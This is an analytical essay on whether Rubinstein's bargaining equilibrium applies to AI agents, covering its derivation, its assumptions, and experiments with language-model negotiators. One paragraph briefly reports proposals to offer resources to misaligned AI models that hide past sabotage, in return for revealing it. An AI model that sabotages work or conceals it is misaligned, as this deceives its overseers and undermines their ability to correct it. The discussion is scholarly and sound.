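# How far Rubinstein's bargaining results apply when humans and AI agents divide resources

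## Rubinstein's model, its prediction and its assumptions

In economics, bargaining theory studies how parties who would both gain from a deal divide the gain. In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), an owner values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £20,000 difference is the surplus. For years economists attributed the price the parties would reach to a vague "bargaining ability", according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). In 1950, John Nash instead derived a division from the parties' preferences alone, but he left the haggling itself out of his model.

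In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein modeled two parties who take turns making offers and who both lose from delay. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, only one division is consistent with rational play. The parties agree on it in the first round, and the more patient party gets more.

Software agents now negotiate for people and firms, and researchers judge them against this result. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) presents a framework for testing agents that run on large language models (LLMs) and bases an efficiency benchmark on Rubinstein's equilibrium. How far the result applies to such agents depends on the assumptions Rubinstein needed to derive it.

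### The game

Two parties divide a surplus of size 1. Party 1 proposes a split. If party 2 accepts, the game ends and each takes its share. If party 2 rejects, it makes a counter-offer one round later, which party 1 can accept or reject, and so on with no limit on the number of rounds. Past offers don't bind either party, and parties who never agree get nothing.

Each party has a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of its value that a share keeps when agreement comes one round later. With δ = 0.9, half of the surplus next round is worth as much as 45% of it now. A more patient party has a higher δ. Both parties know both discount factors.

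Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept in game theory, requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other. Here it rules out almost nothing, as Ray shows in *Binding Agreements I* (2006). Suppose party 1 always demands 0.9 and refuses anything less, while party 2 always offers 0.9 and accepts 0.1. Neither can do better against the other's strategy, and similar strategies can support any other split. But party 1's refusal is an empty threat. If party 2 offered 0.85, a rational party 1 would accept, because getting 0.9 a round later is worth only 0.81 today at δ = 0.9. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must be best replies to each other after every possible history, including those that the planned play never reaches.

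### Deriving the split

Let x be the share party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share party 2 keeps when it proposes. A proposer gains nothing by offering more than the other side needs in order to accept, and what the other side needs is the present value of rejecting and proposing next round. In equilibrium each offer leaves the responder exactly indifferent:

1 − x = δ2 · y

1 − y = δ1 · x

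The second equation gives y = 1 − δ1x. Putting that into the first gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

Party 1 proposes this split at the start and party 2 accepts it.

If both discount factors are 0.9, x = 0.1/0.19, or 52.6% of the surplus. The parties are identical, so the 5.2-point gap between 52.6% and 47.4% comes entirely from going first. The responder can propose only after a round of delay, which reduces the value of the surplus. If party 1's discount factor is 0.9 and party 2's is 0.8, x = 0.2/0.28, or 71.4%, so a modest difference in patience moves the split much further than the order of play does.

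The two equations show that this split is an equilibrium, and a separate argument shows that there is no other. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, and Ray gives a short version. The proof starts with m, the lowest share party 1 could get as proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. When party 2 proposes, it can never get more than 1 − δ1m, because party 1 can refuse and get at least m a round later. Party 1 as proposer therefore never has to concede more than δ2(1 − δ1m), so m is at least 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m). Solving for m shows that party 1 gets at least the share given by the formula above. The same reasoning applied to the highest share shows that party 1 gets at most that share, so the equilibrium division is unique.

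Rubinstein's model has no last round, which also affects its prediction. With a known final round, one can solve the game by backward induction, from the last move to the first, and whoever proposes last can demand everything. A short, known deadline can therefore affect the split far more than patience does. At δ = 0.9 for both parties, the opening party gets 100% of the surplus in a one-round game, 10% with two rounds, 91% with three and 18.1% with four. The swings shrink as the game gets longer, and the share settles at 52.6%.

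### When the rounds get short

A discount factor depends on how long a round lasts. Let r be a party's discount rate, the speed at which value drains away per unit of real time, and Δ the length of a round; then δ = exp(−rΔ). When Δ is small, 1 − δ2 is close to r2Δ and 1 − δ1δ2 is close to (r1 + r2)Δ. The round length cancels, and party 1's share tends to

r2 / (r1 + r2).

The table takes the parties with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 and shortens the rounds while their discount rates stay the same.

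| Length of a round | δ1 | δ2 | Party 1's share if it opens | Party 1's share if party 2 opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.894 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 68.3% | 67.6% |
| towards 0 | towards 1 | towards 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% |

As the time between offers approaches zero, the first-mover advantage vanishes, but patience still affects the split. Although both discount factors approach 1, the split depends on the ratio of the two discount rates and is even only if the rates are equal. Even when software can exchange offers in seconds, speed alone therefore doesn't offset a difference in patience.

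### What the prediction assumes

The derivation uses more than it shows on its face. Seven assumptions matter for AI agents.

1. Delay costs both parties something. Without such a cost, as Muthoo explains, neither side has a reason to give way and the talks can stall for good. Impatience is one source of the cost. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, also found a unique equilibrium where the pressure to settle comes from the risk that negotiations break down.

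2. Each party's patience is fixed, and the other side knows it. Some departures are harmless: *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) contains a proof that the equilibrium stays unique and efficient when the parties give extra weight to the present, as people often do. Certain other time preferences bring back multiple equilibria, with delay and slowly rising offers. For a person, wealth and interest rates help to set the discount rate; for an AI agent, something else may have to.

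3. Rationality is common knowledge: each party is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Party 1 can offer 28.6% in the second case above only because it is sure that party 2 will accept, and party 2 accepts because of what it expects party 1 to do next.

4. Each party knows what a deal is worth to the other. Where that fails, Muthoo notes, costly delay can become the means by which one side credibly conveys what it privately knows.

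5. Nobody can commit beforehand. If party 1 could bind itself to hold out for 80%, party 2 could do no better than settle for 20%, and the outcome would turn on who had bound itself to what.

6. The surplus and the balance of power stay constant apart from discounting. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties' payoffs during disagreement depend on a further game between them, and found that many equilibria can result.

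7. An accepted deal is enforced. The game ends at the word "yes", and nobody can go back on it.

The outcome also depends heavily on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein solved a second version of the game in which each round costs a party a fixed amount instead of a fraction of its share. If the parties are dividing a dollar and each round of delay costs party 1 one cent and party 2 two cents, party 1 takes the whole dollar. If the costs are swapped, party 1 gets one cent. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and when the costs are also small, some of these involve delay. An agent that pays a flat fee for each message is closer to this version than to the one with discount factors, and the formula above would give a badly wrong estimate of its bargaining position.

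Binmore and colleagues report that when a party can refuse an offer and take a deal elsewhere, this option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than what the party would get by bargaining. With both discount factors at 0.9, the responder gets 47.4% of the surplus, so an outside offer worth 40% has no effect, while one worth 60% raises the responder's share to 60%. This result depends on when a party may leave. If it can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final, and there are equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it does not.

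Rubinstein's result depends on two further conditions. First, there must be only two parties. With three or more, uniqueness fails, and almost any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough. Second, the surplus must be finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues note that if a dollar can be split only into whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, every division is an equilibrium, because a party loses less by waiting another round than by making the smallest possible concession. They thought this was seldom a problem in practice, but machine speed makes it more likely. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting one second reduces the value of a party's share by about 1.6 billionths, while one cent is ten billionths of a million dollars. So if two agents divide a million dollars in whole cents, trade offers every second and lose only interest by waiting, every division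 is again an equilibrium.

### The cases, and what it would mean for the result to transfer

AI researchers took up the model early. *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) adapted it, with definitions from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Bargaining and Markets* (1990), to two automated agents that must divide the job of painting a wall. One agent has the paint and the other has the brush, and each wants to paint as little as possible. With discount factors of 0.9 for the agent that opens and 0.8 for the other, the opener paints 28.6% of the wall and the other paints 71.4%. The shares are the same as in the second worked case, but the agents gain avoided work instead of money.

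Kraus and Wilkenfeld assumed full information, rational agents and enforced agreements, all of them common knowledge. They had a fair argument for this with designed agents, because a designer can install the equilibrium strategy and announce it, after which no other agent can do better than play the matching one. If an engineer can supply rationality this way, the theory might fit machines better than people. The argument is weaker for an agent whose behaviour comes from training on human text, since nobody has installed a bargaining strategy in it that could be announced. Kraus and Wilkenfeld named complete information as the most obvious assumption still to relax. They also left open where an agent's time preferences come from. The task specification might include them, or the agent might work them out from its goals.

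The model now has three different applications. In one, an AI agent bargains against a human on behalf of a principal, the person or firm it represents. For example, a retailer's chatbot might agree terms with a supplier's sales manager. The agent may be more or less patient than its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes the principal's real cost of waiting from the discount factor that the principal writes into the agent's prompt.

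In another case, both sides send agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 of the company's employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals without humans approving the terms. They had no fixed protocol for making offers, so even the alternating offers that Rubinstein assumes were missing. In one comparison, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger Claude model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. Rubinstein's formula has no term for bargaining skill, and the theory follows Nash in assuming that bargainers are equally skilled.

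In the remaining application, an AI system bargains for its own goals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer a misaligned model money or computing power in return for honest work or for turning itself in, and notes that researchers disagree about how coherent such models' goals are. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers promising a model resources in the far future if it reveals past sabotage now. Nobody can yet enforce such a promise, so the last assumption on the list is in doubt. Advanced AI systems might also bargain with one another, and DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that they could make credible commitments that humans cannot, which would violate the assumption that nobody can commit beforehand.

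The claim that Rubinstein's result transfers to any of these cases can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that the parties reach the exact split in the formula, which requires every assumption on the list to hold at least roughly. The weaker claim is that patience moves the split in the predicted direction. Binmore and colleagues call it a general result of the model that being more patient is always an advantage. The direction also holds in the fixed-cost game, where the formula doesn't apply but the party that loses less from each round of delay does better. The claim that the parties agree immediately is separate from both. If agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 immediately settled on half each, the outcome would match the prediction of no delay but show no effect of patience. If they haggled for ten rounds and then gave the more patient agent the larger share, the outcome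 would fit the predicted effect of patience but contradict the prediction of no delay.

The choice of discount factors for a test matters for the same reason. When both are 0.9, the equilibrium gives the first proposer 52.6%, which is hard to tell apart from a habit of splitting evenly. When the first proposer's is 0.9 and the other player's is 0.8, the equilibrium gives the first proposer 71.4%, about 21 points more than an even split.

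## What patience and delay cost mean for an AI agent

In an experiment, the designer sets each party's discount factor. Outside experiments, the factor may come from an AI agent's or its principal's preference for getting value sooner, the risk that the chance to agree will disappear, or a number someone typed into a prompt. Any of these can serve as δ in Rubinstein's formula, but they behave differently when rounds get short.

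### Three sources of a discount factor

Delay cost is usually interpreted as time preference. A firm that could earn 5% a year on its money loses about 5% of a deal's value by closing a year late. This loss grows with calendar time, so halving the length of a bargaining round halves the cost of that round.

Besides impatience, the 1986 paper by Binmore and colleagues considers a second incentive to agree, the risk that talks break down. This risk matters even if neither side is impatient. In the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, talks end with probability p after each refused offer. If a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, 1 − p replaces each side's discount factor. A 10% chance of breakdown after each refusal therefore gives the side that makes the first offer 52.6%, the same share as when δ = 0.9.

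Both parties face the same risk p, so it favours neither, but their attitudes to gambles may differ. Suppose p is very small, one party is a firm that runs thousands of negotiations and cares only about its average takings, and the other is a person who values money in proportion to the square root of the amount. The firm gets two thirds of the surplus, because the person is less willing to risk ending up with nothing.

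A discount factor stated in a prompt need not reflect any actual loss from delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes the discount factors in its experiments as announced parameters, which the researchers neither elicited from a human principal nor left the agent to infer. The paper adds that when rounds take seconds, it is more natural to read a discount factor as a risk of breakdown than as a literal dislike of waiting, though its results don't depend on that reading.

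### Economic and strategic patience

When two people bargain, one discount factor measures both the weight a bargainer puts on delay and what the delay really costs, because each round of talks takes real time. Between LLM agents, a round takes seconds, while the wait that costs the principal money depends on software latency, human review and approval procedures. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* therefore separates economic patience, the principal's real cost of waiting in calendar time, from strategic patience, the discount factor set in the prompt, which the agent applies from one round of offers to the next.

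The discount factor in an agent's prompt can differ greatly from the rate at which its firm loses value by waiting. For example, an agent might be told to use a factor of 0.9 per round, with rounds of ten seconds, while its firm loses 5% of the deal's value per year. The firm would take about two years to lose a tenth of that value, but the prompt makes the agent bargain as if this happened every ten seconds.

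A principal who can choose any discount factor for its agent will want one that secures a larger share. The paper varies one agent's discount factor while holding the other's fixed, and leaves open the game in which both principals choose. Rubinstein's formula suggests how that game would go if the agents disclosed their discount factors, believed each other and played the equilibrium. Against an opponent at 0.9, the agent making the first offer gets 52.6% of the surplus if its own discount factor is 0.9, 91.7% if it is 0.99 and 99.1% if it is 0.999. Agreement is immediate in all three cases, so the principal gets the larger share without any real delay. But the other principal has the same incentive, and if both choose 0.99, the agent making the first offer gets only 50.3%.

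If a platform caps the discount factor that principals can give their agents, both principals should choose the cap, and the split will be close to even. Without a cap, each has a reason to raise the number all the way to 1. A principal who writes 1 gets everything if the other writes anything less, and if both write 1, the formula gives zero divided by zero. With or without a cap, the split no longer reflects which principal loses less by waiting.

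This argument depends heavily on the other party believing the agent's disclosed discount factor. A principal could announce 0.999 and privately instruct the agent to use 0.9, so the disclosure is credible only if something commits the agent to that number. The argument also assumes that agents play the equilibrium, but in the paper's experiments the highest setting was not always the best one for the principal. If talks are slow, the principal bears the actual losses from delay, while an agent set to 0.999 has little reason to hurry, even when a human reviewer takes a day over every offer.

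### Speed and the even split

In the limit derived earlier, the split depends only on the ratio of the discount rates, so fast agents don't necessarily split evenly. If a human discounts at 3% a year and an AI system at 0.1%, the AI gets 3/3.1, or 96.8%, however quickly they trade offers.

Breakdown risk changes the result much more than speed does. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a party's bargaining power is 1 divided by the sum of its discount rate and the breakdown rate. A shared risk of breakdown adds the same amount to both parties' sums, so their difference in patience matters less. The table keeps the human's discount rate at 3% and the AI's at 0.1%, with very short rounds and neither party getting anything after a breakdown.

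| Shared breakdown risk per year | AI's share |
|---|---|
| None | 96.8% |
| 1% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 56.3% |
| 100% (one breakdown a year on average) | 50.7% |

The split also depends on what each side would have if talks broke down. Suppose the risk of breakdown is 10% a year, and a breakdown would leave the human with something worth 20% of the surplus and the AI with nothing. The AI's share then drops to 47.6%, so the human gets more than half despite discounting thirty times faster.

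The even-split claim can hold when each refusal risks ending the talks. The table uses a yearly risk of breakdown, but the other side's software may also time out or move on to another seller after a refusal. If every refusal carries a 1% chance of ending the talks and rounds last ten seconds, the breakdown rate is more than three per hour of haggling. A difference of a few percent a year is negligible by comparison, and the opener gets 50.3%. Faster rounds strengthen this effect because they fit more refusals into the same time. Speed doesn't have this effect when the risk depends on elapsed time, as with a quotation that may lapse. Fast agents should therefore split about evenly if the risk comes from refusals and both sides have similar fallbacks and attitudes to risk.

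### When a round costs almost nothing

If neither side loses anything by waiting, the two equations behind Rubinstein's split become the same equation, x + y = 1, and every division solves it. With even a small loss from waiting, the formula gives an exact answer however close the discount factors are to 1, but that answer depends on the surplus being finely divisible, as the case of whole cents showed earlier.

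Rubinstein's model rules out divisions other than the one it predicts by showing that someone could gain by departing from them. Suppose both parties expect to split $100 evenly, and each plans to reject anything worse. A proposer can ask for slightly more than $50, and the responder does better to accept if the extra is smaller than what they would lose by waiting a round. But if offers must be in whole cents and rounds are so short that waiting loses the responder less than a cent, even one extra cent is too much to ask, and the even split stands.

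Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) make this argument in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*. If each party would rather have the whole sum one round later than the whole sum minus one unit now, then every division of the sum, including the most lopsided, is a subgame perfect equilibrium. For risk-neutral parties, this condition means that (1 − δ) times the whole sum is no more than the smallest unit. A particular division requires only that a one-round delay reduce the value of each party's own share by no more than one unit.

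When $100 is divided in whole cents, every division is an equilibrium if a round of delay reduces the value of a party's share by at most 0.01%. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that loss takes about 17.5 hours, so any shorter round meets the condition. The even split remains an equilibrium with rounds of up to 35 hours. Van Damme and colleagues calculate that at 10% a year, any division of a sum up to about $52,000 is an equilibrium with one-minute rounds, and that the limit rises above $3 million with one-second rounds.

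The prediction of immediate agreement also fails. When any division can be an equilibrium outcome, the threat that whoever departs from the expected path will get nothing from then on can sustain a delay of any length. A final deadline restores a definite prediction, but one very different from Rubinstein's. The party with the last offer gets almost everything, however many rounds come first, because the other party can never gain anything by making it wait.

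Van Damme and colleagues objected that Rubinstein's model counts one tiny influence, a minute's interest, but leaves out another of about the same size, the smallest unit of money. They didn't think that real bargainers pay attention to either. For machine-speed bargaining, it is useful to know how much value must be lost per round before Rubinstein's prediction returns. Their proof shows that when both parties have the same discount factor δ, the gap between the opener's best and worst equilibrium shares is less than the smallest unit divided by 1 − δ. In the $100 case, where the smallest unit is a cent, a loss of 0.1% per round narrows the gap to less than $10, and a loss of 1% narrows it to less than $1.

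A 1% risk of breakdown after each refusal can produce losses of that size in ten seconds, but interest can't. A discount factor of 0.9 set in the prompt can too, and it narrows the range to ten cents if the agents act on it. Rubinstein's exact split is therefore more plausible for agents whose instructions specify a per-round cost than for agents whose only delay cost is their principals' cost of capital.

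### Whether the AI is the patient side

The example with 3% and 0.1% assumed that the AI is the patient party. An AI's own nature hardly matters when it bargains for somebody else. A chatbot negotiating for a retailer short of cash, for example, represents an impatient party. The assumption has some support for AI systems with goals of their own, because such a system doesn't age, has no rent to pay, and might care about outcomes centuries away.

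The main consideration on the other side is replacement by a newer model, and its effect depends on who loses when it happens. If replacement ends the talks with nothing for either party, it is a shared breakdown risk and pushes the split towards equality. If a successor with different goals takes over the negotiation, the human can still make a deal but the old model cannot, so the risk should be added only to the old model's discount rate. A model with an expected life of one year would then discount at about 100% a year, and against a human at 3% it would get less than 3% of the surplus. That reverses the original example. A model whose goals concern the state of the world after it is gone is in a better position, if somebody honours the deal.

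An AI agent's running costs do not necessarily weaken its bargaining position. They are a flat amount per message, so the parties are in Rubinstein's fixed-cost game, where the side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the resource. If an exchange costs the AI's side one cent in computing and the human's side fifty cents in working time, the AI is the stronger party. Between two AI agents, the one that is cheaper to run has the advantage.

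Some agents have goals that end with the task. If such an agent cares only about whether a deal closes in the current session, and not about when, it has no cost of delay within that session. Rubinstein's formula gives it the entire resource if the other party does have a cost of delay, but doesn't determine how two such agents would divide the resource.

### What language models' choices about money reveal

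Several studies have asked language models the questions economists use to measure human impatience, such as whether they would take a sum now or more later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, it estimated the amount a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted curves to the results. GPT-4o's curve was hyperbolic, as people's often are, falling steeply at first and then flattening. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. But the main analysis excluded models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so it can't show how common consistent discounting is.

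In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose between $100 now and larger sums after one month to five years. The annual interest rates that best fit the answers ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models generally answered more consistently, but they weren't always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 11.3%, about double that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifteen of the models were also tested with prompts that stated an interest rate to follow, and all scored about 90% or higher. This is some evidence that models can follow instructions about how patient to be, at least in one-off choices.

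Other results look less orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used rewards of up to about $85, most models, including several with extended reasoning, did not choose the later sum more often as the premium grew and the wait shrank. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people, but that the preference was unstable across contexts. The paper's main subject, the small model Qwen3-4B, chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline that only the first option could meet, the model still picked the second about half the time, depending on the order of the options. The strongest models in the comparison chose correctly in 95 to 100% of these cases.

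The stability of the measured preferences depends on what the researchers varied. Fish and colleagues changed the user's name 36 times on six models and saw almost no effect, but a name has little bearing on what advice is appropriate. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that favoured the present or the future, and two reasoning models chose later payments under the future-oriented ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and shifted Qwen3-4B's preference by adding a vector to its internal activations. At the best setting, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4.

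There is little reason to believe the split that Rubinstein's formula gives with these rates, which is 75% of any surplus for GPT-5 mini (3.8%) when it bargains with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.4%). The prompt in *EconEvals* tells the model that it is "making a choice for a user", so a sensible answer reflects what a user could earn elsewhere. The measured rates look much like ordinary returns on savings and investments, and they describe the model's financial advice rather than its own patience. Asking the model to choose for itself wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't receive the money and loses nothing while it waits. Mazyaki and colleagues report that models which reasoned correctly about time also adopted a future orientation for themselves as AI decision makers, but stating that orientation doesn't show that they lose anything by waiting.

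Even taken at face value, the rates concern months and years. At 11.4% a year, a ten-second round reduces the value of a share by about 0.000004%, far too little to determine how $100 is divided in whole cents. Better evidence would come from agents that lose something with each extra round, for example because their training penalised long negotiations.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Rubinstein's model assumes the same discount factor for every round of delay, and hyperbolic discounting like GPT-4o's violates that assumption. In *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, Kodritsch (2012) shows that the equilibrium is still unique if delaying agreement from now to the next round hurts each party at least as much as any later postponement. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present, meets this condition. The split then depends only on the discount factor for the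 first round of delay, which Kodritsch warns against estimating from choices about the distant future.

That warning is especially important when bargaining happens at machine speed. Suppose a person marks down anything that isn't immediate by 10% and hardly discounts after that, while an AI agent discounts at a steady 5% a year. With ten-second rounds, the person loses a tenth of their share by refusing an offer and the agent loses almost nothing, so the agent gets nearly the whole surplus, whatever the long-run rates are. This may never happen in practice, since most people probably count the next ten seconds as "now". The studies of language models start at delays of weeks or months, so they don't show whether the models do the same.

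When a later round of delay hurts more than the first, bargaining can again have many equilibria. In one of Kodritsch's examples, a party barely minds a one-round delay but places no value on anything she would get later than that. The usual equilibrium gives her 90 cents of a dollar. In another she gets nothing, because she expects that refusing would lead to a two-round delay, and a deal that late is worthless to her now. Kodritsch suggests that preferences broadly like these could arise when each generation of bargainers lives for a limited time and cares only partly about the next. An AI agent that has a known retirement date and gives limited weight to its successor's goals might fit that description.

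## Whether learned agents bargain as the equilibrium predicts

### What the equilibrium asks of the parties' beliefs

A rational party can still be unsure what to offer, because the best offer depends on what the other side will refuse. Rubinstein's split follows only if each party also reasons about the other's reasoning, many layers deep.

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. A responder can get at most the whole surplus next round, which is worth 0.9 today, so a rational responder accepts anything above 0.9. A proposer who knows this can be sure of 0.1. Nobody can then get more than 0.91 by proposing, because the other side can refuse and secure 0.1 a round later, which is worth 0.09 today. A responder who knows this accepts anything above 0.819, so a proposer can be sure of 0.181. Each step shrinks the range of possible shares by a tenth, and it takes 44 steps to narrow the range to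 less than one percentage point. At a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 459 steps. Shorter rounds push discount factors towards 1, so agents that bargain faster need more steps. An agent can skip the steps by solving Rubinstein's two equations, but it should act on the answer only if it expects the other side to do the same.

This reasoning must also hold after a party makes an offer that the theory rules out, when the other side has to decide what the offer implies about future play. In *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (2019), Amanda Friedenberg shows that uncertainty about how the other side would respond to such a surprise can be enough to delay agreement. Her bargainers know all the payoffs, are uncertain about each other's play only after a surprise, and believe in each other's rationality for as long as the observed moves allow it. They may still hold back a good early offer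 because they fear it would make the other side more optimistic about what comes later. Rationality and a shared belief in it therefore do not guarantee immediate agreement or Rubinstein's split. The parties also need the right beliefs about how each would react to moves that neither expects.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld's designer could settle such beliefs by announcing an agent's strategy, but another agent can learn how a trained language model reacts to an odd offer only by making one. For weaker models, even the first layer fails. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the prompt told both agents to refuse such contracts. The three flagship models never agreed to such a contract in self-play, so for them the doubt concerns the higher layers.

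### How people bargain

People also depart from the equilibrium. In 1989, Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth tested alternating-offer games with different lengths and discount factors. Players who went first did better, but the outcomes didn't closely match the equilibrium for players who care only about money, and the pattern of refusals suggested that fairness mattered. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which used unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. In its best-fitting model, players adjust from the previous agreement and are biased towards refusing unequal offers.

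Most such bargaining experiments imitate delay by shrinking the prize. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) delayed the payments themselves. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal postponed one player's money by a week and the other's by a month. The player with the shorter delay had a significant advantage, although about half of all opening proposals were even splits and the average effects were below 3.5% of the prize. About three quarters of the games ended in immediate agreement.

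The small effect is only weak evidence against Rubinstein's model. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game, and that shared risk reduces the effect of any difference in patience. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the formula gives the opener 57.5% with weekly delays against an opponent with monthly delays, and 56.9% with the delays swapped, a gap of about half a point. The players behaved as if they and their opponents cared more about the near future than a steady rate implies. When the experimenters delayed everyone's payment by an extra week, so that nobody could get money immediately, the advantage of shorter delays was no longer significant.

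### People against GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses one of Ochs and Roth's games, with GPT-5.4 in place of some of the human players. Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. Player 1, whose discount factor is 0.6, proposes in the first and third stages. Player 2, whose discount factor is 0.4, proposes in the second. If player 2 refuses the third offer, both get nothing.

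Backward induction predicts that player 1 will open by offering 16 of the 100 points and keeping 84. In the third stage, player 2 would accept next to nothing, so player 1 can keep all 100 points. Those points are worth 60 to player 1 one stage earlier, so in the second stage player 2 has to offer 60 and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to player 2 in the first stage, so player 1 has to offer 16.

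Of the 78 participants, 26 played each other, 26 played GPT-5.4, and 26 played GPT-5.4 knowing that an AI agent's points might determine their own pay. Human openers offered other humans an average of 41.7 points and the AI 38.2. Only two of their 390 opening offers were as low as 16. Offers fell by almost a point per game over the ten games, so experience slowly moved people towards the prediction.

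GPT-5.4 was no closer to the equilibrium. It opened with an offer of 40 in 128 of 130 games in one treatment and 125 of 130 in the other. When Fu and colleagues later asked the same model for 260 more opening offers, each with an explanation, 74.6% of the offers were 40 and 10% were 16.

As a responder, the model turned down offers that a payoff-maximising player would accept. In repeated trials it accepted 30% of the time when offered 24 points, 62% when offered 30 and 98% when offered 38. After refusing, it usually proposed 60 points for player 1 and 40 for itself, but discounting reduces its 40 points to 16. Refusing 30 points therefore left it 14 points worse off even if player 1 accepted the counter-offer. In the experiment itself, 40 of its 41 refusals were followed by a counter-offer that was worth less to it, after discounting, than the offer it had refused.

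Given these acceptance rates, the equilibrium offer is a bad choice for player 1. Against GPT-5.4, a player 1 who opens with 38 can expect about 61 points, while one who opens with 16 is nearly always refused and ends up with about 36. An opening offer of 40 is therefore close to the best reply to the model's own behaviour as a responder. The refusals resemble the empty threats that subgame perfection rules out, but GPT-5.4 carries them out.

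The model's explanations cited discounting and strategy more than fairness, but that doesn't show it had solved the game. One explanation, which Fu and colleagues give as representative, was that player 2 could get at most 16 by refusing, because all 100 points in the third stage would be worth only 16. The figure is correct, but the reasoning is wrong because player 2 doesn't propose in the third stage and would get nothing there. The 16 comes from keeping 40 points in the second stage. The two calculations agree only because 1 − 0.6 happens to equal 0.4. If player 2's discount factor were 0.5, the correct figure would be 20, but the model's method would give 25.

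The counter-offer of 60 matches the backward-induction solution for the second stage. But GPT-5.4 also claimed 60 as player 1 in the first stage, where the equilibrium share is 84. A rule of always giving player 1 60 points fits both choices, and so does dividing the points in proportion to the two discount factors. With only one pair of discount factors, the experiment can't separate these rules. It also can't isolate the effect of patience, because player 1 is more patient and also makes both the first and the last offer.

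People accepted about 86% of unequal opening offers from the AI when its points benefited nobody, and 97.6% when those points might go to a person. All games in the second condition ended in agreement, compared with 98% in the first and 92% between humans. An AI agent acting for a firm may therefore meet less resistance to an unequal offer if the other side has in mind a person who would gain from it.

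### Language models against each other

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller alternate offers on a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and each agent's prompt includes both discount factors. The main benchmark is an equilibrium for bargaining with private information, rather than Rubinstein's original game, because only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. In this equilibrium, a first offer can fail because the seller is still finding out which kind of buyer it faces.

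That benchmark predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. They agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting, but only 66.2% after. Private information doesn't explain the extra rounds, since the benchmark already allows for it.

The shares changed with patience, but much less than predicted. The table compares the two most unequal settings. The complete-information column averages Rubinstein's formula over who makes the first offer.

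| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's share, complete information | Buyer's share, paper's benchmark | Buyer's share, self-play | Buyer's share, flagships from different providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.1% | 40.2% | 46.1% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 89.1% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 80.6% |

The benchmark predicts a swing of 78 points between the two settings, but the swing in self-play was 31 points. The complete-information formula gives nearly the same shares as the benchmark, so the buyer's private knowledge explains little of the shortfall.

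The order of play is a sharper test than patience. An agent could favour the more patient side just because the prompt stresses patience, but the advantage of opening comes from the logic of offer and counter-offer. Averaged over the paper's four patience settings, Rubinstein's formula gives the buyer 8 percentage points more for opening than for responding. The buyer actually got 1.3 points more, 54.1% against 52.8%. As with GPT-5.4's 60–40 split, whose turn it was to propose made little difference, and the shares depended far more on who was patient.

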